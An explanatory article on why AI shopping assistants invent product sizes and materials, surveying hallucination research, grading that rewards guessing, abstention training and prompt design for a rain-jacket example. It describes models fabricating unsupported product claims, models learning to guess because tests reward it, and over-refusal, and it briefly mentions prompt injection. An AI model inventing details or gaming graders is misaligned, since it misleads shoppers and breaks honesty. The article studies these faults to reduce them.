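# Fabricated Product Details in AI Shopping Dialogue: Why Language Models Invent Sizes and Materials, and Whether Prompting Prevents It

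## What a fabricated product detail is

A fabricated product detail is a specific statement about a product, such as a measurement, material or feature, that a language model has made up. Language models are programs that write text in response to text, and shops use them to answer customers' questions, recommend goods and draft product pages. Researchers call this kind of error hallucination, meaning fluent output that is false or has no basis in the model's source. A shop's source is usually short and incomplete, and when a question is about something it leaves out, the model can make up a plausible answer.

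A shop sells a rain jacket. The product record, which is the shop's stored data on the jacket, has five attributes: price, colour, shell fabric, lining material and pocket size. The seller filled in the first three ($90, navy, nylon) and left the last two blank, so lining material and pocket size are missing values. The actual jacket has a polyester mesh lining and a pocket 14 centimetres deep. A shopper asks which fabrics the jacket uses and whether a phone 16 centimetres long will fit in the pocket. The model might write any of the following four replies.

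| Reply | Compared with the record | Compared with the jacket |
|---|---|---|
| "The shell is nylon." | Supported | True |
| "The shell is cotton canvas." | Contradicted | False |
| "The lining is polyester mesh." | Unsupported | True, by luck |
| "The pocket is 18 centimetres deep, so your phone will fit." | Unsupported | False |

The canvas reply is a contradicted claim. The record lists a different material for the shell, so comparing the two reveals the conflict. The replies about the lining and the pocket are unsupported claims because the record neither supports nor contradicts them. Both are fabricated details. The lining reply happens to be true, but the model guessed it without any information about this jacket's lining.

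Blanks like these are common. *TACLR* (2025), which describes a system for automatically identifying product attributes, reports that the values sellers provide are often incomplete or inaccurate, and that the problem is especially severe on second-hand platforms such as China's Xianyu.

### Faithful to the record, true of the jacket

The lucky guess about the lining shows that a reply can fail a check against the product record and still be right about the product itself. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define these two standards formally in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*. Let R be the reference text (here, the product record) and c a single claim in an answer.

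- An answer fails on faithfulness if it contains any claim c that R does not support, written R ⊭ c.
- An answer fails on factual correctness if it contains any claim c that R contradicts, written R ⊨ ¬c, or any specific, checkable claim that is untrue.

Failing to support a claim is a weaker condition than contradicting it. A blank pocket field, for example, neither supports nor contradicts "18 centimetres". The two tests give the same result for three of the four replies. The nylon reply passes both, and the canvas and pocket replies fail both. Only the mesh lining reply gets different results, failing on faithfulness but passing on correctness.

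A shop should judge its assistant's replies by whether the product record supports them. Valjakka and colleagues mostly object to faithfulness tests in general-knowledge quizzes, where a correct answer loses marks for adding a true fact that the short answer key omits. They exempt tasks in which the model works from supplied evidence, as a shop assistant does. The shop also can't inspect the product each time the model replies, so it can only check the reply against the record. The same process produced the true lining and the false pocket, so a shop that accepts unsupported details when they happen to be true has no way to stop the false ones.

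A reply can be faithful to the product record and still be false, because the record itself may be wrong. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a supplied text stating that Google was founded in 2001. A model that answers "1998" is correct but unfaithful to its source. If the jacket's maker switched from nylon to polyester last spring and the seller never updated the listing, "the shell is nylon" is faithful but false. The seller can find that error in the listing and fix it once for every later customer, whereas an invented pocket depth appears only in one shopper's chat, and the next shopper may get a different number.

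The research literature calls these faults "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" hallucination, but papers define the second term differently. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) uses "intrinsic" for a contradiction of the source and "extrinsic" for an addition that the source cannot verify, and it notes that extrinsic additions are often accurate. *The Map of Misbelief* uses "intrinsic" in the same way but "extrinsic" for content with no grounding in the model's training data. The terms "contradicted" and "unsupported" avoid this confusion.

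### Why the shopper rarely notices

All four replies have the same flat, confident tone, and 18 centimetres is a reasonable depth for a jacket pocket. The shopper has usually not seen the record and cannot touch the jacket, so they have little to go on except the wording.

A model's wording is a poor guide to whether its answer is correct. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people exam and trivia questions with a model's answer and explanation, and asked them to estimate the probability that the answer was correct. The estimates were scored by AUC, the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discernment scores 1. The 122 participants who read the models' ordinary explanations averaged between 0.589 and 0.602.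 The probabilities the models assigned to their own answers scored between 0.746 and 0.781, so these probabilities held considerable information about which answers were likely to be wrong, but the explanations conveyed very little of it.

Longer explanations made people more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. An explicit "I am not sure" did lower their confidence, which suggests that readers will use a warning if the model gives one. The models in that study (GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o) are old, and none of the questions concerned shopping. But most participants lacked the specialist knowledge to check the answers, much like someone asking about a jacket they can see only on a screen. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) had assistants argue for assigned answers, some true and some false, and found no evidence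 that the true ones were more persuasive; if anything, the false ones persuaded people slightly more.

A gap in a product's record can mislead a shopper even when no model is describing the product. *TRACE* (2026), which describes a system that fills in missing catalogue attributes from other evidence, notes that shoppers may then expect something different from what is delivered. In a controlled experiment, pages with the added attributes cut the rate of missing or incorrect items by 1.08% and raised completed checkouts by 0.48%. These effects are small, but they suggest that such details affect what people buy and whether it turns out to be what they wanted.

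### How a reply comes about

Before the model writes anything, the shop's software assembles one long text. It typically starts with the system prompt, which contains the business's standing instructions to the model. The prompt for the shopping agent in *RealWorldShop* (2026), a test of such agents, includes the rule "Do not invent product attributes" and also bans inventing prices, stock levels and delivery times. The prompt in *MMShopBench* (2026), another test, has a rule that applies more directly to the jacket's pocket. The model may state a dimension only if it can quote the figure from the product's own information, and otherwise it should write "not labeled" or leave the figure out. The product record, the conversation so far and the shopper's new question follow the system prompt. All of this has to fit into the context window, the text the model can refer to while it writes, which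 Anthropic's *Glossary* compares to a working memory.

The model then calculates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. A token is a word or a fragment of one; for Anthropic's Claude models it averages about 3.5 English characters. The software picks one token according to those probabilities and adds it to the end of the text, and the model calculates again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply.

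Suppose the reply so far ends with "The shell is". The word "nylon" appears a few lines earlier, next to "shell fabric", so it is by far the most likely continuation. Now suppose the reply ends with "The pocket is". The input gives no pocket depth, but the model still assigns every token a probability, and the plausible candidates include "18", "15" and the "not" of "not listed". Which one it picks depends on what training has made likely at that point. Nothing checks the finished sentence against the record unless the shop adds a separate step to do it. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how much randomness goes into the pick, doesn't help much. At a low temperature the model settles on the most probable depth for jacket pockets in general, which is still a guess about this jacket.

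Training has two broad stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, including many descriptions of jackets that give linings and pocket sizes. The resulting model is good at continuing text but has no particular tendency to answer questions. A teaching page from the University of New Mexico demonstrates this with two versions of a small model, Ministral-3-8B. The version that has only had pretraining continues the user's message because "nobody told it this was a conversation". Post-training then turns the pretrained model into an assistant. It uses example dialogues and then, commonly, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank alternative replies and training makes the model more likely to write the kind they ranked higher.

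Neither stage can teach a model the contents of a record that the seller wrote last week. Shops therefore rely on retrieval, in which software searches a catalogue or the web for relevant material and adds it to the model's input. Grounding also requires the answers to be based on that material. Google Cloud, which sells tools for the purpose, says that grounding "reduces the chances of inventing content". It doesn't eliminate them, because retrieval will fetch the jacket's record with the word "nylon" and the same two blanks.

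When a product record leaves an attribute blank, the model should abstain, meaning it should say that the information is not available. *Simplicity is Enough* (2026) describes an agent for product questions that builds abstention into its procedure. The agent searches the product database exactly once, splits the customer's message into separate questions, answers each one word for word from the stored features, and puts any question about a missing attribute on a list for escalation. Its instructions forbid a second search, partly so that it cannot hide a real "not found" by rewording the query. For the rain jacket, it would answer the question about the shell and escalate the questions about the lining and the pocket. The opposite mistake to fabrication is over-refusal, such as telling the shopper that information about the shell fabric is unavailable when the record gives it.

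### The same fault before chatbots

Shops used machines to write product descriptions well before they used them to chat with customers about products. *Information Discovery in E-commerce* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) traces this history. Human copywriters wrote the early descriptions, until catalogues grew too large for shops to afford this. Voice assistants such as Alexa and Tmall Genie added to the demand for short texts generated from a list of attributes. A 2017 system combined sentence templates with statistics about which attributes matter most. Later systems used neural networks, which wrote more freely and fluently but could get the facts wrong.

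Chan, Chen and colleagues addressed that problem in *Stick to the Facts* (2019). They define a faithful description as one that sticks to the product's attribute information, so an unfaithful one departs from it. They wrote that other researchers had paid the problem little attention, and they repeated this in the abstract of the version they posted online six years later, *Stick to Facts* (2025).

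Their remedy, the Fidelity-oriented Product Description Generator, is based on the observation that the facts in a description are mostly in its entity words, which name things like a material or a brand. Each input keyword therefore has a label giving its entity type, and the generator stores the keywords in a memory indexed by label. It writes with a recurrent neural network, an older design that produces text one word at a time while keeping a running summary of what it has written. At each step, the network receives the previous word and that word's label. To choose the next word, it first weighs the labels in the memory, then uses them to look up the keywords. When describing the rain jacket's fabric, for example, it would give the most weight to the label for materials and so find "nylon".

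Chan and colleagues report that the generator raised the fidelity of the descriptions by 25%, but that figure does not show how many descriptions still contained an invented detail. Such details remain possible because the memory steers the network towards the seller's words, but the network still composes the sentences around them. It could, for example, give a garment a zipper that is not in the keywords. If the garment happened to have one, the claim would be true by luck but still unsupported, as with the mesh lining.

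Language models have grown much larger over seven years, but they still invent product details. *CARTBench* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude-Opus-5, on 169 cases built from real shopping requests and 1,603 product records, with any blanks in the records left unfilled. A language model graded the replies, and a human expert reviewed the grades. Every model made unsupported product claims, which were the largest category of failures on required behaviour, at 30.8%. This figure does not measure how often replies go wrong, and the two best models met more than 95% of the requirements. Another 22.1% of failures stretched a fact in the record into a promise about the particular customer. For example, an assistant might read "nylon" and assure the shopper that they will stay dry on a week's trek.

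There are three competing views on how to stop models from inventing product details. The first is that models invent details because training rewards a confident guess over admitting that information is missing, so the shop should choose or train a model that has learned to abstain. The second is that a capable model won't invent missing details if the shop writes a clear enough system prompt. The third is that the shop should rely on software instead of the model's judgment, checking each claim against the product record and correcting or blocking unsupported ones before the shopper reads them.

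## The view that models learn to guess in training

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, make the most developed case that training causes models to invent facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They argue that pretraining leaves a model prone to such errors even if every sentence in the training text is true, and that post-training fails to remove the tendency because the tests developers use to compare models give more marks for guessing than for admitting ignorance.

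### Why true training text still leads to false statements

The argument about pretraining compares writing statements with sorting them. The sorting task, which Kalai and colleagues call Is-It-Valid, is to label each statement in a large set as valid or as an error. If the statements are about jackets, for example, half come from accurate text about jackets and half are plausible falsehoods picked at random. Any language model can do this task, because it assigns a probability to every text it could write. A statement is labelled valid if its probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of plausible falsehoods, and an error otherwise.

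A model that sorts badly must also write falsehoods. Let err be the probability that the model writes something false. Then:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err_iiv is the share of the pile the model sorts wrongly, and |V| is the number of valid statements. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a pocket's depth, which has one true value and dozens of believable false ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and the share of real text those statements make up.

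The factor of 2 arises because falsehoods fill half of the pile. A falsehood above the cut-off makes up 1/(2|E|) of the pile, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is at least twice as much. True statements can also fall below the cut-off, and these make up twice as large a share of real text as of the pile. A well-calibrated model gives everything below the cut-off the same total probability as real text does. The true statements there can receive very little of that probability, because each gets at most 1/|E|, so most of it goes to falsehoods.

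Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too much or too little probability to the statements above the cut-off, scaling those probabilities up or down would improve its predictions of the training text, and training tends to make improvements that simple.

False answers are still not inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed list and otherwise writes "I don't know" never invents anything, though it would predict ordinary text very badly. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a plain-language summary of the research, makes the same point about language models, which can abstain when uncertain. But pretraining alone won't teach them to do so.

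### Facts that appear only once

The bound matters most for facts that follow no pattern. A model can learn spelling from regularities, but it has no rule for working out the pocket depth of a particular jacket. Kalai and Vempala (2024) proved an earlier result for such arbitrary facts in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, and the 2025 paper extended that result to cover questions and abstentions. Both versions rely on the singleton rate, the share of training statements whose fact appears exactly once.

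Suppose the training text gives the lining materials of 1,000 products, 600 of them six times each and 400 once each, for a total of 4,000 statements. The singleton rate, which is the share of statements about products mentioned only once, is 400/4,000, or 10%. A method that goes back to Alan Turing uses this rate to estimate that about 10% of future statements will concern products that haven't come up at all. If shoppers ask about products as often as the text mentions them, around 10% of their questions will be about linings that the model has never encountered. A calibrated model will answer many of these questions anyway and get most of them wrong.

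The full theorem subtracts some corrections. With N training statements and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, it holds with 99% probability that:

err ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

For 4,000 statements, the third term is about 1.34. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing here and the example only illustrates the idea. With 100 million statements, the same singleton rate and 50 plausible materials, the two corrections are about 0.041 and 0.015, which leaves a guaranteed error rate of about 4.5%, minus δ.

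The theorem also assumes that every possible answer is equally likely beforehand. This assumption fits linings poorly, because if most jackets have polyester linings, a model that always guesses polyester will often be right. It fits exact measurements better. The theorem also counts only false answers, but a shop has to worry about unsupported guesses that happen to be correct too, so the theorem would understate the share of replies that have no support.

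Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often facts appeared in training. They trained simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 film records listing actors, title, director, genre and year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of generated records that were false rose from about 0% to about 50%. The two shares also rose together in language models fine-tuned on short biographies.

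Miao and Kearns then repeated as little as 5% of the training examples. This made the models overconfident about the repeated facts and cut false statements by up to 40% without reducing accuracy. The reduction was significant in six of eight set-ups. A developer could use repetition to reinforce well-known facts in a model, but it can't help with a jacket that a seller listed last week.

### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

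Post-training teaches models to abstain to some extent, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the way developers grade models works against this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with even a 5% chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. They looked at ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, may give abstaining less credit than an answer containing factual errors.

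In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version published in *Nature*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) show how this can favour the worse model. They gave two OpenAI models 4,326 short factual questions.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |

On accuracy alone o4-mini wins, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers.

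Their remedy is to penalise errors and to state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1−t) points. If the model's answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 60% sure of an answer can expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain. At 80% it can expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. Setting t at 0 brings back ordinary grading, under which a model should always guess.

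Telling models the penalty for a wrong answer did not make them careful enough. Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on the same questions and wrote the scoring rule into each one. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but with penalties of 3 and 9 points all four scored below zero, the score they would have received for answering nothing.

The same experiment included a simple safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. With no scoring rule in the question, this cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. But when one point was deducted for each error, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the safeguard improved the scores of all four models at every penalty. When there was no penalty for errors,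 the models were told never to abstain, and the safeguard picked the better of the two answers instead.

This is good evidence that common tests reward guessing, but weaker evidence that they cause models to guess, because nobody in these experiments trained two otherwise identical models under different grading rules. GPT-5-mini is also a partial counterexample, because OpenAI released it even though declining 63% of the questions lowered its accuracy. A developer can therefore choose caution over a higher leaderboard score. Developers may have other incentives, such as customer satisfaction and sales, which could also favour giving an answer over admitting that there isn't one.

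### From forgotten facts to blank fields

The theory about singletons chiefly concerns facts that a model has to recall from training. A shop's assistant is given the product record, and the problem arises when a detail in that record is blank. Kalai and Vempala acknowledge this limit. They see "no clear statistical argument" for why a model must make errors about a text it has been given, because software could compare the output with the text and filter out the mistakes. They also note that models do add facts missing from a supplied document, even when told to use only what is there. The mathematics of pretraining therefore does not show that a shop's assistant must invent details, and Kalai and Vempala's reasoning in effect supports checking its replies with software.

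The argument about grading applies more easily to shopping dialogue. Kalai and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong test still rewards a guess when a search returns nothing useful. A model that has learned to guess in that situation may well do the same when a lookup returns a product record that doesn't list pocket depth.

This view could be extended to explain which details a model invents. Product descriptions usually name a material and a size, and a writer who doesn't know what the lining is made of leaves it out. The words "The lining is" are therefore nearly always followed by a material and hardly ever by "not stated". When the product record doesn't give the material, the most likely continuation is whatever is typical of the category, which for a rain jacket might be polyester or mesh. This explanation is an inference, and the nearest support for it is two remarks by Kalai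 and Vempala. They observe that a sentence about someone eating a tuna sandwich for lunch can be very likely text and still be false of nearly anyone it names. They also note that a model is unlikely to break off with an admission that it has no idea, because its training text rarely contains such retractions.

A shop could easily test the inference by taking jackets whose linings it knows, deleting the lining from their records, and asking the assistant about each one. If the inference is right, the assistant should name the most common material more often than that material actually occurs in those jackets.

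A shop needs to change the scoring rule before using it. Suppose 90% of rain jackets have polyester linings and the record for one jacket doesn't list its lining. At t = 0.75, guessing "polyester" has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6, so under this rule the model should guess. That is reasonable in a quiz, where only the truth of the answer counts. But a shop needs replies to be based on the record, so it would have to count any unsupported detail as an error, even a true one. The guess would then lose 3 points every time, and the model should always abstain.

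### The competition inside the model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied what happens inside a model just before it answers a question it should decline. They used ten models from five families, including Qwen, Llama and Gemma. The models had between 3 and 14 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which is small compared with the leading commercial models.

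The questions came from three test sets, 1,000 from each. SQuAD 2.0 pairs questions with passages that sometimes lack the answer, and MuSiQue includes questions whose source material is missing a necessary document. These unanswerable questions resemble a shopper's question about an attribute left blank in the listing. The third set, KUQ, has questions with no definitive answer.

Nguyen and colleagues calculated a margin from the scores that a model gives to the possible first tokens of its reply. They took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as the first token of "Don't know". A positive margin predicts that the model will answer. The sign of the margin matched what the model did in 97.6% of cases.

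The margin was usually lower for unanswerable questions, and it separated them from answerable ones with an average AUC of 0.811, where 0.5 is chance. The models therefore had a good deal of information about whether an answer was available. This often wasn't enough to stop them from answering, as between 11% and 41% of unanswerable questions, depending on the model, still had a positive margin.

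Nguyen and colleagues looked for the components of a model that determine whether it answers or abstains. They put an adjustable gate on each component and had an optimiser open or close the gates to separate answerable from unanswerable questions. They then applied pressure to open all the gates, and separately to close them all, and looked for gates that resisted. In a typical model, about 5% of components had such gates. Some of these components promoted answering and others promoted abstaining. Those that promoted answering tended to be in earlier layers, so the push towards an answer had already built up by the time the others took effect.

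Nguyen and colleagues next multiplied the output of the abstaining components by up to three. The share of unanswerable questions that the models answered fell from 29.6% to 19.7%, but over-refusal on answerable questions rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. In effect, the models became more reluctant to answer anything. Even with the output multiplied by 1,000, they still answered some unanswerable questions.

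Dividing the components into two opposing groups is also a little too simple. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the components that favoured answering, the models answered more often, because those components also helped to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

Nguyen and colleagues trained a small, separate classifier to decide whether the model should answer, based on the individual contributions of these components. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more often than decisions based on the models' own margins, and it reduced over-refusal from 32.0% to 12.7%.

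Nguyen and colleagues found that a model can detect that a passage lacks the answer and still give one. This is consistent with the view that models learn to guess in training, but it doesn't establish where the habit came from, since they examined models that were already trained and did not vary the training.

### Rewarding "I don't know"

If training produces guessing, different training should reduce it. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried this with reinforcement learning, using fixed scores instead of human rankings. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong answer scored −1, and "I don't know" scored r, a value they varied between runs. A model should then answer only when its chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2, or 65% when r = 0.3.

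They trained two small models on multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-4B, no option to abstain | 67.5% | 32.5% | – |
| Qwen-3-4B, option to abstain | 65.4% | 27.3% | 7.3% |
| Qwen-3-4B, trained with r = 0.3 | 48.0% | 10.3% | 41.0% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, option to abstain | 44.8% | 48.6% | 6.6% |
| Granite-3.3-2B, trained with r = 0.3 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% |

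Giving Qwen the option to abstain had little effect without training. Training reduced its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%, but also reduced its correct answers by 19.5 percentage points. It would probably have answered nearly half of the declined questions correctly. Its choices were still better than declining at random, since about 82% of the answers it gave were correct, up from 67.5%. Granite, trained with the same reward, learned to abstain on every question, which guaranteed 0.3 points each time.

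On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite trained with r = −0.25 never abstained. It had hardly ever written "I don't know" before training, so the reward had almost nothing to reinforce. To fix this, Jha and colleagues trained it, before the reward training, on examples in which they had replaced a random 30% of the answers with "I don't know". Wrong answers then fell from 54% to 26%, and correct ones from 46% to 35%. Shoppers' questions are also open-ended, so the mathematics results are probably the better guide to what a shop could expect. But the test sets had only about 100 questions, so small differences between these figures mean little.

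It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from learning when to abstain. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared three methods of abstention training with a simpler setup in which the model always answers and separate software withholds answers that look unreliable. The comparison used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and three sets of factual questions.

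A model can lower its error rate just by answering less, so they compared methods at the same answer rate. If c is the share of questions answered and r₀ is the error rate when the model answers everything, the error rate among the answers given is

r₀/c − G_ans − ((1 − c)/c) × G_dis

G_ans is the net number of wrong answers that training turned into right ones, per question answered. G_dis is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. Suppose a model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong, and software withholds 20 answers, 16 of them wrong. That leaves 24 errors in 80 answers, or 30%. The formula gives the same figure, since 0.4/0.8 − 0 − 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.3.

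One of the three methods, TruthRL, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for an error. On average, 84.3% of the answers the trained model withheld would have been wrong. The figure was 84.6% for software that sampled several answers and measured how far their meanings differed. TruthRL still had a lower error rate because its training had also made the model better at answering.

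Zhang and colleagues therefore trained the models only for accuracy and used outside software to decide when they should abstain. The best version was a small classifier that read the model's internal activity. When the methods answered the same share of questions, this combination's average error rate was 1.5 percentage points lower than TruthRL's, 8.1 points lower than R-Tuning's and 9.4 points lower than UCPO's. The margin over TruthRL is small, and the combination won only 17 of 27 individual comparisons.

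Outside software was much easier to adjust, though, because a developer can change how often the assistant answers by moving a threshold. Changing the reward for abstaining during training did not set a model's caution dependably. With TruthRL, raising that reward from −0.5 to 0.5 moved the answer rate by less than 5 points in eight of nine cases. Jha and colleagues had the opposite problem with Granite, which went from never abstaining to always abstaining as the reward rose from −0.5 to 0.3.

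Zhang and colleagues asked only questions that relied on the model's memory, and they leave tests with supplied documents to future work. A shop that rents its model from another company usually can't retrain it or read its internal activity. It could still generate several replies to each question and compare them, though this takes more computation. That check would catch a pocket depth that changes between replies, but it could miss a polyester lining that the model invents every time.

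## The view that a well-written prompt prevents invention

People who favour prompting see invented details largely as a problem of missing instructions, which a shop can add to its system prompt in an afternoon even if it can't retrain the model. When a shopper asks what a jacket is lined with and the record is blank, the model could give the likeliest answer or reply that the lining isn't listed. Without an instruction about which the shop prefers, it falls back on habits from training, which favour giving an answer. Supporters of prompting can accept that training produces these habits, but they expect a capable model to drop them when the shop states its preference clearly.

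### What developers tell shops to write

Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* is a guide for businesses that build on the company's Claude models. It first recommends explicitly allowing the model to say "I don't know". Anthropic says this "can drastically reduce false information" but gives no measurements. The guide also recommends telling the model to use only the supplied documents, not its general knowledge. For documents longer than about 20,000 tokens, the model should copy the relevant passages word for word before it starts the task. It can also check its own draft by looking for a quotation that supports each claim and deleting any claim that has none.

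Anthropic's *Customer support agent* gives a complete prompt for a fictional insurer called Acme. The prompt contains product information, five sample exchanges and five rules, the first of which is "Only provide information about insurance types listed in our offerings." Anthropic suggests a target of 100% accuracy for information that the prompt supplies. But the rules only cover products that Acme doesn't sell, not missing details of the products it does sell. For example, the prompt doesn't give the deductible on Acme's collision coverage, and no rule covers how the model should respond if a customer asks for it.

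Anthropic's advice for shops is closer to the rain jacket problem. *Commerce agent* describes a ready-made shopping agent that states products, prices, availability and store terms "only from tool results in the conversation", meaning data returned by the shop's own systems. The grounding rules are in the system prompt. Shazal and Koen (2026), in *A guide to the anatomy of effective commerce agents*, explain that instructions relevant to a third or more of customer traffic belong there, while the agent can load rarer ones when needed. They also tell shops to test whether every attribute in a reply "traces back to returned data" and whether the agent reports missing data.

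In these guides, the developers don't promise that a prompt will prevent invention. Shazal and Koen warn that "a prompt rule is one injection or one bad sample away from being skipped". An injection is an instruction that someone has planted in text the model reads, and a bad sample is an unlucky pick among the possible next tokens. They are discussing orders, payments and similar actions, for which they want limits written into the surrounding code, but a bad sample could also produce an invented lining. The developers treat the prompt as a starting point and use tests to find out how well it works.

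The retail policy in *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2025) bans invention more directly. The benchmark tests customer-service agents on simulated customers played by another language model, and the store's policy is the agent's system prompt. The policy includes the sentence "You should not make up any information or knowledge or procedures", which applies to anything the user or the tools have not provided. It also bans subjective recommendations and tells the agent to transfer the customer to a human only when it cannot handle the request itself.

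The database lists one office chair's material, colour, armrest type and backrest height, but not its seat width. If a customer asks for the width, the policy forbids guessing but doesn't provide an alternative reply. It also isn't clear that the agent should transfer the customer, because answering product questions is part of its job.

The test is weak evidence of whether the ban works. An agent passes a task if the database ends up in the right state and its messages contain the required information, so it can invent a seat width and still pass unless the invention changes what the customer orders. Yao and colleagues also tested agents with the policy removed from the prompt. GPT-4o's success rate fell only slightly in the retail version, from 61.2% to 56.8%, where the rules are mostly common sense. It fell from 33.2% to 10.8% in an airline version with more arbitrary rules. Instructions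 seem to matter most when they require something the model wouldn't do anyway. If models do tend to guess, a rule about blank attributes is probably one of those instructions.

The experiment also somewhat supports the idea that prompting needs a capable model to work. Under the same retail policy, GPT-4o averaged 0.46 tool calls per task with a nonexistent identifier, such as a made-up order number, while the weaker GPT-3.5 averaged 2.08. Both models are old, and Sierra, the company whose researchers built the test, reported in 2026 that leading models routinely pass more than 80% of tasks in the test's older versions, including retail.

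### How the parts of a prompt work

A prompt can't rule out an invented lining, but it can make one less likely than an admission that the record has no answer.

The product record gives the model words to copy, such as "nylon" for the shell. What the model writes for a missing value depends largely on how the software puts the record into the prompt. If the software leaves out empty attributes, the prompt contains a price, a colour and a shell fabric, but no sign that the shop has a field for the lining. If it writes "lining material: null", the model has something to copy for the lining too.

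The source rule tells the model to use only the record. It is meant to keep out words such as "polyester" that come from descriptions of other jackets. But the model still needs general knowledge to understand and answer the question. It must know that a jacket's shell is its outer layer, and that a 16-centimetre phone won't fit entirely inside a pocket 14 centimetres deep. A better rule is worded to require that facts about this jacket come from the record, while still letting the model use its general knowledge.

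Permission to abstain lets the model reply "not listed" when a product detail is missing. Under a ban on invention alone, the model still has to write something, and most shop prompts also instruct it to be helpful. Giving it the exact sentence to use when a detail is missing resolves that conflict.

Examples show the model what a good reply looks like. Anthropic recommends at least four or five, but the examples need checking as carefully as the rules. In the Acme prompt, the sample reply about electric car insurance lists cybersecurity protection and flatbed towing. Neither appears in the product information earlier in the prompt, so the example shows the model a reply that embellishes its source. The examples should also include questions that the record does answer, or the model may learn to decline to answer too often. Shazal and Koen similarly advise matching every test case in which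 the agent should refuse with one in which it should help.

Requiring the model to quote the product record or write "null" makes it look up the value before it answers. A reply that begins with "The lining is" commits the model to naming a material before it has written anything about what the record contains. If the model first writes "null" for "lining material", its reply to the customer is much more likely to say that the material isn't listed. A jacket's record is only a few lines long, so the model hardly needs help finding the right passage, and the benefit would come from the order in which it writes things. Checking a finished draft is harder in one respect, because "polyester" is already in the text and the model has to detect that nothing in the record supports it.

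### Two prompts for the rain jacket

A shop in a hurry might write this:

> You are a friendly expert on outdoor clothing. Answer every question fully and accurately.
>
> Rain jacket. Price: $90. Colour: navy. Shell fabric: nylon.

A stronger version could read:

> Answer customers' questions about the jacket below.
>
> Price: $90. Colour: navy. Shell fabric: nylon. Lining material: null. Pocket size: null.
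>
> 1. Take facts about this jacket only from the lines above. Never fill a gap with what is typical of rain jackets.
> 2. "Null" means the seller hasn't told us, not that the jacket lacks the feature.
> 3. Before replying, write down each attribute the customer asks about and copy its value exactly. If there is no value, write "null".
> 4. For each null, say the listing doesn't give that detail and offer to ask the seller. Answer the other questions normally.
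>
> Example: a customer asks about colour and weight. Write "colour: navy; weight: null". Then reply, "It's navy. The listing doesn't give the weight, but I can ask the seller."

The shopper asks which fabrics the jacket uses and whether a 16-centimetre phone will fit in the pocket. Under the weak prompt, the model can copy "nylon" for the shell from the record. The record doesn't mention a lining, but "fully" and "expert" both push the model towards naming one. "Accurately" doesn't help much, because many rain jackets do have a polyester lining, and the easiest continuation is something like "with a polyester mesh lining". That happens to be true of this jacket, so the shop would have no reason to notice the problem until a customer asked about a different one. The model would also be guessing the pocket depth, and a wrong guess could lead someone to buy a jacket that doesn't hold their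 phone.

Under the strong prompt, the model should first write "shell fabric: nylon; lining material: null; pocket size: null". It then tells the shopper that the shell is nylon, but that the listing doesn't give the lining material or the pocket size, so it can't say whether the phone will fit, and it offers to ask the seller. The shop's software can remove the first line before the shopper sees the reply. Rule 2 prevents a different mistake, which is taking the missing lining material to mean that the jacket is unlined.

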